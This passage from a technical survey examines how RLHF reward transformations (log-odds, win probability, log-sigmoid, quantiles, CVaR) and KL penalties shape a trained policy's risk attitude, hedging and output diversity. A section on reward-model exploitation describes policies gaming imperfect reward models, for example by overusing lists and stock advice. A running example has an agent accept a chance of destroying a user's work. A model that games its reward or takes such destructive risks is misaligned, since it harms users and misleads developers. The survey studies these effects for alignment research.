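Changing what a policy is rewarded for can change both the scale of the rewards and their curvature, meaning how far H lies between W and C. Calandriello and colleagues also give the optimum for a policy that maximizes its chance of beating an opponent, where that chance takes the place of the score. If the opponent always answers W, the largest gap between these chances is only 0.46, so at β = 1 the policy stays close to the reference. To isolate the effect of curvature, one can stretch the rewards until the gap between C and W is 3.30 again:

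| Reward, at β = 1 | Position of H between W and C | C | H | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of beating W, unstretched | 0.86 | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Chance of beating W, stretched | 0.86 | 49% | 47% | 5% |
| Log-odds score | 0.67 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Worth, rescaled to the same gap | 0.31 | 80% | 12% | 7% |

In each of the last three rows, C is 10.8 times as likely as W, because that ratio depends only on the gap between their scores. H's share ranges from 12% to 47%.

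The positions of H are also the policy's thresholds for accepting a gamble on C when its specific answer might be wrong. A reward that raises the threshold therefore also makes the policy hedge more often when it could give C for certain. Lowering β reduces this needless hedging but doesn't change the threshold.

### A preference for mixtures

Expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities, but the KL penalty is not. At β = 1, always answering C has a score of 3.30 and a penalty of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, so its value is 1.69. Always answering H has a value of 0.99. A policy that answers C or H with equal probability has a lower average score than always answering C, but its penalty is 0.71, so its value is higher, at 2.03.

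So the objective ranks the coin toss above both policies it mixes. Like the developer's wish for more than one cat name, this ranking violates the independence axiom, so expected utility cannot reproduce it.

Zeng and colleagues classify the penalized objective as perturbed utility, in which a person maximizes expected reward minus a convex penalty that depends on the choice probabilities. The penalty may represent a limited capacity to process information or an aversion to ambiguity. They contrast this with random utility, the approach Sun and colleagues use, which adds noise to each option's value. Perturbed utility gives the same choice frequencies as the Bradley–Terry model if β = 1 and the reference is uniform, so a rater who picks C over H 75% of the time could be judging noisily or randomizing on purpose.

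A trained policy's randomness comes from the penalty, which developers add to keep the model close to one that already writes well and to limit how far it can exploit errors in the reward model. They can therefore treat the penalty as a training device that doesn't reflect anyone's preferences between lotteries. On that reading, the average score in the first term still has to rank lotteries correctly, so the penalty doesn't settle whether Bradley–Terry scores can serve as expected-utility values.

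### The reference policy as a gamble

The value of the best policy, β ln E_ref[exp(s/β)], is also the certainty equivalent of the reference policy's lottery under exponential utility. This is the score that an agent with vNM utility exp(s/β) would accept for certain in place of the lottery. *Data-driven nonlinear expectations for statistical uncertainty in decisions* (2016) connects certainty equivalents of this kind with a KL penalty, and *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies the same identity to a training loss. The exponential gives extra weight to large values, which is cautious for a loss but risk-seeking for a score, because high scores are good.

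Since exp(s) is the worth w, the agent's utility is w^(1/β). This brings back the raters who agreed on every finished output:

| vNM utility | Sure score worth as much as the reference policy | β at which the best policy has this value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 2.57 | 0.5 |
| w (Rater B) | 2.15 | 1 |
| √w | 1.78 | 2 |
| ln w = s (Rater A) | 1.32 | approached as β grows |
| −1/w | 0.61 | none |

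Rater A's value is the reference policy's average score, and the formula gives a higher value at every β. *DARC* (2026) derives the mirror image of this formula, which gives the cautious rater's value. In the notation used here, that value is −β ln E_ref[exp(−s/β)]. It is the lowest value an adversary can give the lottery by shifting probability toward bad outputs, when the KL penalty for the shift is added to the value. At β = 1 it equals 0.61.

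A varied reference policy is valuable because training can keep its good outputs and discard most of the bad ones, not because the trained policy prefers gambles. Suppose one reference policy always answers H, and another answers C two thirds of the time and W otherwise. Both have an average score of 2.20. At β = 1, training from the first can't achieve a value above 2.20, because the penalty is infinite for any answer the reference policy never gives. Training from the second can reach 2.91 with a policy that answers C 98% of the time. This improvement requires the policy to tell good outputs from bad ones, so the exponential utility doesn't describe how a policy chooses when it can't tell them apart.

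### Loss of variety

Language models usually produce less varied outputs after preference training, and researchers disagree about how much of this the objective causes. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that under common settings, the policy that best satisfies the objective gives nearly the same style of answer every time, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose variety. The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and at a β of 0.001 the policy effectively gives only one answer.

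GX-Chen and colleagues identify a different problem when rewards are equal. If two cat names have the same score and the reference policy produces one of them 100 times as often as the other, the optimal policy keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β. Their remedy raises the reward of good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. This increased variety without reducing quality in tests on language models and a model that designs molecules.

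*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected return itself, and treats weak regularization as an incomplete explanation. This fits the example, since a policy with no penalty should always answer C.

By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized objective has a unique optimum that gives every output a nonzero probability, as long as the reference policy does. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy.

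These results are compatible with those of GX-Chen and colleagues. In the running example at β = 0.1, W keeps a probability of about one in 80 trillion, which is too small to matter to any user. The penalty preserves more variety than having no penalty, but very little when the score gaps are many times larger than β.

Limits on what a model can represent can further reduce the variety of its outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, where the ideal policy would produce only valid outputs and keep the base model's variety among them. If the model can't represent that policy, training has to produce a different one. At β = 0.01, a policy with a validity rate one percentage point higher scores better even if its divergence from the base model is almost 1 greater. A policy that repeats a few valid outputs can therefore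 score higher than a varied one that makes slightly more mistakes.

Some loss of variety is welcome, however. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a policy can become less random by giving fewer wrong answers, while its correct answers stay as varied as before. In the running example, H and C are both true, and C's share of the true answers rises from 40% under the reference policy to 67% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.5. Part of the change at β = 0.5 is therefore a loss of variety among true answers.

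Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both effects in the open Olmo 3 models. They compared 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, mainly by their average difference in meaning. One line of models, Think, lost 62% of the base model's variety when it learned to imitate example answers, and another 4% during DPO. A second line, Instruct, lost 38% and 23% at the same stages. The final reinforcement learning stage, which had no KL penalty and used automatically checked rewards, changed variety by 5% or less on average in either line.

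The formula for π* can therefore explain at most the variety lost during DPO, since imitating examples doesn't optimize a preference score. Narrowing among correct answers made up 38% of the lost variety on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, variety fell by 63%, although a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

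### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues propose a different goal, preference matching, in which the policy reproduces the raters' choice proportions:

π(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)), with the sum over all outputs y′

In the running example, this gives the shares from Luce's rule, 73% C, 24% H and 3% W. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among penalties and bonuses that depend on an output's probability, only an entropy bonus of weight 1 leads to this policy, up to terms that don't affect the optimum. This bonus is the average of −ln π(y) and replaces the KL penalty.

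The argument for matching is clearest for questions of opinion. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, a policy that maximizes the average score without a penalty will always give that answer and never the one the other 49% prefer. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. A model that names the first policy 99% of the time hides the disagreement among respondents.

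Preference matching fails badly when applied directly to text. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, its perplexity, which is lower for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. They suggest this happens because there are too many meaningless texts. With a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so even if each scored 50 points below a good answer, together they would take practically all the probability.

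The proposed method applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 under ordinary training to 1.57. The advantage was smaller at β = 0.1, where ordinary training reached 1.53 and the new method 1.33.

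Paraphrases can distort matching even when all the texts are sensible. Suppose H can be worded in ten equally good ways and C in only one. Matching gives each wording of H a weight of 9, so the policy hedges 76% of the time, even though three out of four raters prefer C to each of these wordings. The KL optimum avoids this if the reference policy splits the 30% probability it gives H among the ten wordings, because their total weight stays the same.

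Slocum and colleagues look for a compromise by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β on outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(s(y)/α). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy in the running example is 72% C, 25% H and 3% W, which is close to exact matching.

In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, larger values of α produced more varied answers and better-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The method beat DPO by 10% on the hardest school mathematics problems, where a model needed at least one success in 128 attempts, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined well before full proportionality, and chose intermediate settings.

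Training by competition between policies doesn't produce matching either. In Nash learning, a policy maximizes its chance of beating the best possible opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C beats every rival more than half the time, so without a penalty the solution is always to answer C. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) proves that no smooth, learnable transformation of the preference probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a given target policy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead to represent groups of raters in proportion to their size, using the comparisons to work out which divisions into groups are possible. A developer can adjust how far the policy moves from proportional representation toward the output that beats all others.

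Maximizing a vNM utility never requires mixing when the results are known, so none of these proportional policies follows from it. They also don't satisfy the most users. If 75% of users want C and 25% want H, a policy that always answers C gives 75% of users what they want, while one that answers C 75% of the time and H 25% of the time satisfies only 62.5% on average. Matching the proportions therefore has to be justified by fairness to the minority or by the value of variety.

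It also requires the raters' disagreement to reflect their tastes. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer, since hardly anyone would want a policy to give wrong answers as often as raters mistakenly choose them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF data they used. They add that much of this may be random error, in which case favouring the majority removes noise. Error can't be distinguished from taste with only one judgement per pair. Asking the same raters again could help, because people with stable tastes would repeat their choices, while careless raters would often reverse theirs.

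## Changing the scale or the objective before optimizing

A developer who doubts that a policy should maximize the average raw score can apply an increasing function to the scores before averaging them, or keep the scores and replace the average with another summary, such as the average over the policy's worst outputs. Neither change requires new comparisons, and both affect which gambles the policy accepts. Researchers mostly proposed these methods for other purposes, so the resulting risk attitude is often a side effect.

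### One family of objectives

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a family of training objectives that includes the usual one. Training compares each output y of the policy with a rival output y′ from a fixed distribution, and maximizes

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. Suppose Ψ gives the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), of a win probability q. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, each comparison then contributes s(y) − s(y′). The rival's score doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF.

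With a single fixed rival, the family also covers every other risk attitude that fits the comparisons. The chance q of beating that rival rises with the score, so any increasing function of the score is also an increasing function of q. The comparisons determine q but not which function Ψ to apply to it. Averaging worths, which suits Rater B, corresponds to Ψ(q) = q/(1 − q), and the cautious rater's utility −1/w corresponds to Ψ(q) = −(1 − q)/q.

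Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to log-odds on statistical grounds. On that scale, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If every comparison in the data favours one output over another, the fitted gap between their scores is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces the losing output, however large β is. Small samples are often this one-sided by chance, since an output that 80% of raters prefer wins three comparisons out of three about half the time. A separate reward model offers some protection because, in practice, its training stops before the gaps become infinite. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

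Their remedy is to use the win probability itself, Ψ(q) = q, which is bounded. Suppose two outputs are equally common in the data and raters always choose the same one. Their win rates against the data are 0.75 and 0.25, so the rewards differ by only 0.5. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference odds of the preferred output by e⁵, about 148. Their method, identity preference optimization, fits the policy to the labels without a reward model and did better than DPO on small illustrative problems.

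### Winning as often as possible

Maximizing the chance of winning can conflict with maximizing the average score even if the Bradley–Terry model is exact. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three outputs whose scores are 0, ln 9 and ln 2. A policy that can choose freely should always produce the second output under either objective. Suppose, however, that the policy must produce the first output exactly twice as often as the second. The highest average score then comes from giving the first output two thirds of the time and the second one third. This mixture averages ln 9/3, or 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third output. But the third output beats the first in 2/3 of comparisons and the second in 2/11, so it beats the mixture with probability

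2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99, or 50.5%

A policy that lacks a fact faces a similar constraint, so the constraint is less artificial than it may look. The mixture is a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the good result, and the third output is the safe option. Maximizing the average score favours the gamble when the chance of the good result is above 31.5%, but the gamble beats the safe option more than half the time only when that chance is above 34.4%. One third lies between these thresholds, so the two criteria disagree. Munos and colleagues add that a KL penalty can impose a softer version of such a constraint.

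In the running example, the threshold for committing to a specific answer is 0.86 when the rival is W, 0.62 when it is H and 0.46 when it is C. If the rivals come from a reference policy that answers W 30% of the time, H 50% and C 20%, the threshold is 0.65, close to the 0.67 that raw scores give. The policy commits more readily against stronger rivals because a hedge seldom beats a strong answer. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* returns its confidence that a response beats a fixed reference response, so the choice of reference sets a risk attitude.

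The effect is much larger for the agent that can free up disk space at the risk of destroying the user's work. It accepts a 0.2% chance of destroying the work when the rival is the destroyed work, 44% when the rival is the modest clean-up, and 80% when the rival is the successful thorough clean-up. Against a strong rival, the modest clean-up loses almost as often as the destroyed work does, so the agent has little reason to avoid destroying the work.

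In Nash learning, the rival is whichever policy is hardest to beat. Win probability against a fixed rival still works as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but "beats more than half the time" may not be transitive between lotteries. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with nine outputs, numbered 1 to 9, where raters always prefer the higher number. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5/9 of comparisons. Bradley–Terry scores spaced five units apart would produce nearly the same cycle. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, even though the raters rank individual outputs consistently.

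Munos and colleagues justify win probability differently. They train a preference model that takes both outputs as input and predicts which one raters prefer, so the method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model and can represent preferences that form cycles. They also prove that if each training pair consists of two independent draws from the same distribution, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give the correct average win rate for each output against that distribution, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case the gaps between scores depend on which outputs were common in the data, so the result favours win rates over score gaps.

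That is a good statistical reason to trust an average win rate, but it doesn't show that people want to rank gambles by it. Setting up training as a contest doesn't determine the unit of payoff either, since Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that the payoff can be log-odds instead of probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy in a log-odds contest is the one with the highest average score.

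### The logarithm of the chance of being good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from an explicit aim. They want the policy to produce the outputs that the reference policy would produce, given that the output is good. By Bayes' rule, the target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · P(good | y)

With a reward u and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β). If u(y) = ln P(good | y) and β = 1, this policy equals the reference policy conditioned on the output being good. Other values of β raise P(good | y) to the power 1/β, so a β below 1 strengthens the preference for outputs that are likely to be good, and a β above 1 weakens it.

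Wang and colleagues count an output as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is then

u(y) = ln σ(s(y) − s(ref))

where s(ref) is the score of the reference output for that prompt. The formula needs a reference because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt would change ln σ(s(y)), and with it the risk attitude, but it cancels out of the difference between two scores.

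In terms of worths, the reward equals −ln(1 + w(ref)/w(y)). It rises almost one-for-one with the score for outputs far below the reference and is nearly flat for outputs far above it. Suppose one output beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, optimizing the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second output instead of the first by about 10, while optimizing the transformed reward multiplies them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish two such outputs, or that people would care much about the difference. They conclude that "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities."

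The table gives the acceptance threshold in the running example for five functions of the win probability q:

| Quantity averaged | Compared with W | Compared with H | Compared with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q/(1 − q), proportional to worth | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| q, the win probability | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ln q, the log-sigmoid reward | 0.895 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
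| −(1 − q)/q, proportional to −1/w | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The log-sigmoid threshold approaches 0.67 for very strong reference outputs and 0.92 for very weak ones. The transformation therefore always makes the policy more cautious than raw scores do, but at most as cautious as the rater whose utility is −1/w.

The derivation doesn't justify this extra caution. It assumes that the policy can choose each output, but a policy that lacks the fact can only choose between hedging and committing. Applying Bayes' rule to that choice would favour committing whenever that is more likely overall to produce a good output, so the thresholds would be the lower ones for win probability. Training instead averages the logarithms of the chances, which much more heavily penalizes an answer that is unlikely to be good.

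### What the log-sigmoid experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on models that are small by current standards, with 220-million-parameter reward models and the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with a range of KL penalties. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference outputs. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model, trained predictors on the scores, and used the predicted 85th percentile as the reference score.

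At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw one, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. Policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer outputs with very low or very high scores. They also produced fewer answers formatted as lists and fewer suggestions to consult a professional, both of which the reward models overvalued.

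The choice of reference mattered, because applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since this shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same constant.

The transformation also changes how rewards for different properties combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Both responses have the same total log-odds. If raters judge the two properties independently, the chance of being good on both is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second. The sum of a response's log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of this chance, so a very high score on one property can no longer make up for a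 poor score on the other. In experiments that trained for both properties at once, this sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores.

### Rewards that use only the order

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. If the reference policy produces 30% W, 50% H and 20% C, the quantile rewards are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, and the acceptance threshold is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. For a weaker reference policy with 50% W, 30% H and 20% C, the threshold is 0.60. Neither threshold would change if raters chose H over W 99.9% of the time instead of 90%. The implied risk attitude depends on how often the reference policy gave each kind of answer, which has no obvious connection with what users want.

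Quantiles solve a computational problem. The best policy under a KL penalty includes the factor 1/Z, where Z is an average over everything the reference policy might produce. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles of continuous scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores, so Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). With Z known, each output has its own target value for ln(π/π_ref), and training can fit these targets by least squares without pairing outputs. Training still averages over outputs, because where the policy doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, the least-squares fit is the mean of their targets.

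A developer can apply a further increasing function to the quantile. Matrenok and colleagues show that for a broad class of such functions, the choice of function does not change the best policy once β is small enough. This result applies when the quantile of each output is known, but not when an answer's correctness is uncertain. In the uncertain case, for example, taking the logarithm of the quantile raises the first threshold above from 0.71 to 0.81.

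Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. The most informative comparison is with REBEL, which fits differences between raw rewards. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the quantile method's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6% with one data set and 49.8% with another, compared with 46.3% and 39.5% for REBEL. On programming problems, the quantile method's solutions passed 32.7% of tests, DPO's 30.2% and REBEL's 26.1%.

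These gains can't be credited to the quantile scale alone, since REBEL also differs in learning from pairs of outputs. The chat experiments used a reward model trained by regression on absolute ratings, so they don't test whether quantiles improve on Bradley–Terry scores. Both methods also showed much less bias toward long answers than DPO, which suggests that using reward values directly, instead of converting them to preferences, reduces this bias.

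GOPO (Choi et al., 2026) also discards the score gaps, but it ranks outputs sampled from the current policy. The value of a hedge then depends on which other outputs the policy produces at that stage, so the risk attitude can shift during training.

### Replacing the average with a risk measure

Risk-sensitive methods keep the scores but change how training averages them, whereas the methods so far change the quantity being averaged. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of results. At α = 0.1, a policy's value for a prompt is the average score of the worst 10% of its outputs.

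For a gamble between a good and a bad result, with a safe option in between, CVaR multiplies the highest chance of the bad result that the policy accepts by α. In the running example, this limit on the chance of a wrong answer is 33% when raw scores (log-odds) are averaged and 3.3% under CVaR with α = 0.1. With worths instead of log-odds, it falls from 69% to 6.9%. CVaR makes the policy more cautious on both scales, but the choice of scale matters as much as before. In the disk clean-up example, the limit on the chance of destroying the user's work falls from 24% to 2.4% with raw scores.

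CVaR also violates the independence axiom. Everyone in the running example prefers C to H, so independence requires that a policy that answers W 10% of the time and C otherwise be preferred to one that answers W 10% of the time and H otherwise. The two policies have the same CVaR at α = 0.1, because the worst 10% of outputs are all W in both. Measures that give some weight to every quantile, and more to the bad ones, would rank the policy with C higher here but still violate independence in other cases.

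*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill et al., 2024) applies such measures to agents that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. A static measure is computed from the distribution of total reward. A nested measure applies the risk adjustment at every step to the value of what may follow, which makes it easier to compute but harder to interpret. Suppose a task ends in W with probability 25% and in C otherwise. If a single random draw decides the result, CVaR with α = 0.5 gives the task a value of 1.65. Now suppose the result is W only if two coin tosses both land tails. If the first toss lands tails, the worst half of the remaining results is W, so the value at that point is 0. Before the first toss, the worst half of the possibilities is that it lands tails, so the nested value of the whole task is also 0, although the final odds are the same.

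Zhao and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for both kinds of measure. They assume that the probability of a rater preferring one finished trajectory to another is a known function of the difference in reward, such as the Bradley–Terry curve. The developer chooses α. One of the paper's aims is to protect minorities of users whom some responses harm, but the risk measure is applied to a single score that already pools everyone's judgements, so the worst 10% of outputs by that score are not necessarily the outputs that hurt the worst-affected 10% of users.

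*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies the caution instead to the developer's uncertainty about the scores. It defines a trajectory's score as the log-odds of beating an average trajectory, and uses a Beta distribution to represent uncertainty about that chance. Starting from a uniform distribution, a trajectory that has won its only comparison has an estimated chance of 67%, with a 10% probability that the true chance is below 32%. For a trajectory that has won 90 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is 89%, with a 10% probability that the true chance is below 85%. The policy then maximizes CVaR, so it avoids behaviour that raters have rarely compared.

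Xu and colleagues found that this outperformed other methods in mazes and robot control, especially in the worst cases. It could also help with rare disasters, where scarce data tends to shrink the score gaps, though the policy would also avoid good but unfamiliar behaviour. The calculation doesn't account for a rater's own attitude to gambles.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) controls another risk, that the model drifts away from the reference model during training. The method adds a term to the DPO loss that applies a nested risk measure, token by token, to the log-ratio between the reference model's probabilities and the trained model's. In tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, it usually predicted preferences at least as well as earlier methods, with less drift. Its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed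 baseline was 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO.

None of these risk-sensitive methods estimates how much risk raters would accept.

### Curbing the exploitation of reward-model errors

A developer can defend a transformation without claiming that it recovers anyone's utility. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that pushes scores very high tends to exploit them. If a transformation stops this, the outputs improve, regardless of the raters' attitudes to gambles. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the transformed reward reduced the use of lists and stock advice that the raw reward had encouraged, which supports this defence.

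Wang and colleagues' evidence, however, consists of win rates for finished outputs, and a win rate is a bounded measure of quality. In one test of helpfulness, an output counted as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's outputs, the same point at which the transformed reward begins to level off. They report consistent results for other cut-offs, and a language-model judge compared outputs directly, so the improvement is probably real. But no test measured whether the policy took the risks users would want.

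The transformation also corrects only the top of the scale, because it is nearly linear below the reference. Wang and colleagues recommend using a good, achievable response as the reference. In the disk example, if the reference is the successful thorough clean-up, the gap between the modest clean-up and the lost work shrinks only from 6.91 to 6.80, and the policy still accepts a 19% chance of destroying the user's work. It accepts an 8.6% chance if the reference is the modest clean-up and 0.13% if it is the lost work. A developer who chooses the reference to prevent exploitation at the top of the scale therefore also changes how much risk of lost work the policy accepts.

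A developer can also limit exploitation by raising β, which leaves acceptance thresholds unchanged. Wang and colleagues mention methods that a developer could combine with theirs, such as averaging several reward models and collecting new comparisons as training proceeds. These methods can change the scores by correcting errors, but they don't deliberately reshape the scale.

The defence is therefore reasonable for tasks in which the policy usually has little uncertainty about what it is producing. Where the policy must choose under uncertainty, the developer should check the threshold that the transformation implies and change it if necessary. If users wanted a 90% chance of a correct answer before giving up the hedge, a log-sigmoid reward with a reference slightly worse than W would produce that threshold in the running example. The developer would first have to learn from some other source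 that users want 90%.

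## Collecting judgments that carry information about risk

If developers doubt that average scores rank gambles as users would, they can collect new judgments instead of reshaping the old ones. Raters could choose between an output and a gamble on outputs, say how much they would pay for a better output, or compare several samples at once. Users could also describe their own attitude to risk.

### Standard gambles over outputs

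In the running example, a rater would read the factual question and the answers W, H and C, and learn which are correct. The rater then chooses whether a user should receive the hedged answer H or the answer of a system that gives C 80% of the time and W otherwise. If the rater prefers the system when it gives C 90% of the time but prefers the hedge when it gives C 70% of the time, further questions narrow down the point of indifference. If the rater is indifferent at 80%, u(H) is 0.8 on a scale from 0 for W to 1 for C. A policy trained on raw scores would answer without hedging when its chance of being correct was between 67% and 80%, where this rater prefers the hedge.

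One such answer is enough to fit a curve with one free parameter. An exponential curve that gives W a utility of 0 and C a utility of 1 has the form

u(s) = (1 − e^(−ks)) / (1 − e^(−3.30k))

Setting u(H) to 0.8 gives k ≈ 0.41. This rater is more cautious than Rater A, whose utility is the score, and less cautious than the rater whose utility is −1/w. The curve predicts that the rater would exchange the very vague answer V for a 49% chance of C, whereas raw scores predict 33%. A second standard gamble, with V as the sure option, tests this prediction. If the rater's answer matches it, the developer can apply the curve to the prompt's other scores before averaging them. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assumes less about the curve's shape. It asked each of 15 participants eight standard-gamble questions and joined the resulting utilities with straight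 lines.

The fitted curve may not hold for other prompts. In the disk clean-up example, it would lower the accepted chance of destroying the user's work from 24% to 3.7%, but some users might not tolerate even 1%. A developer can ask users whether they prefer the modest clean-up or a thorough one with a 1% chance of losing their work.

Raters don't have to name their point of indifference, which many people find hard to do. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* infers it from people's choices between a fixed outcome and gambles with various chances of a worse one. If raters are as noisy as Rater A, 200 choices near the point of indifference give an estimate of it with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

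Language models may be poor substitutes for human raters when the judgments involve risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* reports that models often treated lotteries with a $10 prize as arithmetic problems and picked the option with the higher expected value. Differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more. Models might respond differently to gambles over outputs, which have no dollar amounts to multiply, but a developer would need to test this.

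### Distortions in the answers

The step from "indifferent at 80%" to u(H) = 0.8 assumes that the rater takes the stated chance at face value, which many people don't. Under the weighting function Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, an 80% chance of a gain gets a weight of only 0.61. A rater who weighs chances this way and is indifferent at 80% has a u(H) of 0.61, below the 0.67 that raw scores imply. The rater's answer therefore suggests more caution than the scores do before this correction, but less after it. The distortion is proportionally larger near certainty, where the rater treats a 1% chance of losing the work like a 9% chance.

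The hedged answer may also appeal to raters simply because it is certain. A developer can test for this by having raters choose between an even chance of H or W and a gamble that gives C with probability q and W otherwise. If u(H) is 0.8, a rater who maximizes expected utility would be indifferent at q = 40%. The rater with Tversky and Kahneman's weights would be indifferent at about 19%, which would suggest a u(H) of 0.38. The bias therefore remains without the sure option, but a large gap between the estimates made with and without that option is a reason to trust neither.

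Such gaps are common. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave 267 people a set of lottery choices that included four checks of this general kind. Only 25% of the participants passed all four, compared with about 6% expected if people chose at random.

Health economists have long faced this problem, because they use standard gambles to value states of health. *QALYs without bias?* confirms that standard gambles give higher values than time trade-offs, in which people say how much lifespan they would give up for better health. It then corrects both for loss aversion, probability weighting and the curvature of utility. One such correction, by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker, fits prospect theory to people's choices, keeps the estimated utilities, and discards the probability weights and loss aversion. *Debiasing or regularisation?* examines whether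 the remaining utilities should count as a person's true preferences.

A developer who applies the correction is deciding that part of the raters' caution is a mistake. This decision is easier to defend if raters change their answers when they see the odds as counts, such as 80 correct and 20 wrong answers among 100 users.

The result of the chosen gamble also doesn't affect the rater. Rethink Priorities concludes from behavioural economics research that people's actual behaviour is a more valid sign of their risk attitudes than their hypothetical choices. Sending the result to a real user would make the choice affect that user, but still not the rater.

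### Payments for better outputs

Whitfill and Slocum, whose theorem shows that the labels alone cannot determine trade-offs between prompts, also asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two outputs instead of the worse one. The data cover more than 25,000 pairs of outputs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. Five labellers supplied the answers and reported that naming a sum took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. In some cases, the labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. No money changed hands, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and real payments usually don't differ much.

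Whitfill and Slocum's training method resembles DPO, but it adjusts the policy until the difference in implicit reward between two outputs matches the amount the labeller would pay. As in DPO, the implicit reward for an output is β ln(π/π_ref). Before training, they divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that labellers who named larger sums did not count for more.

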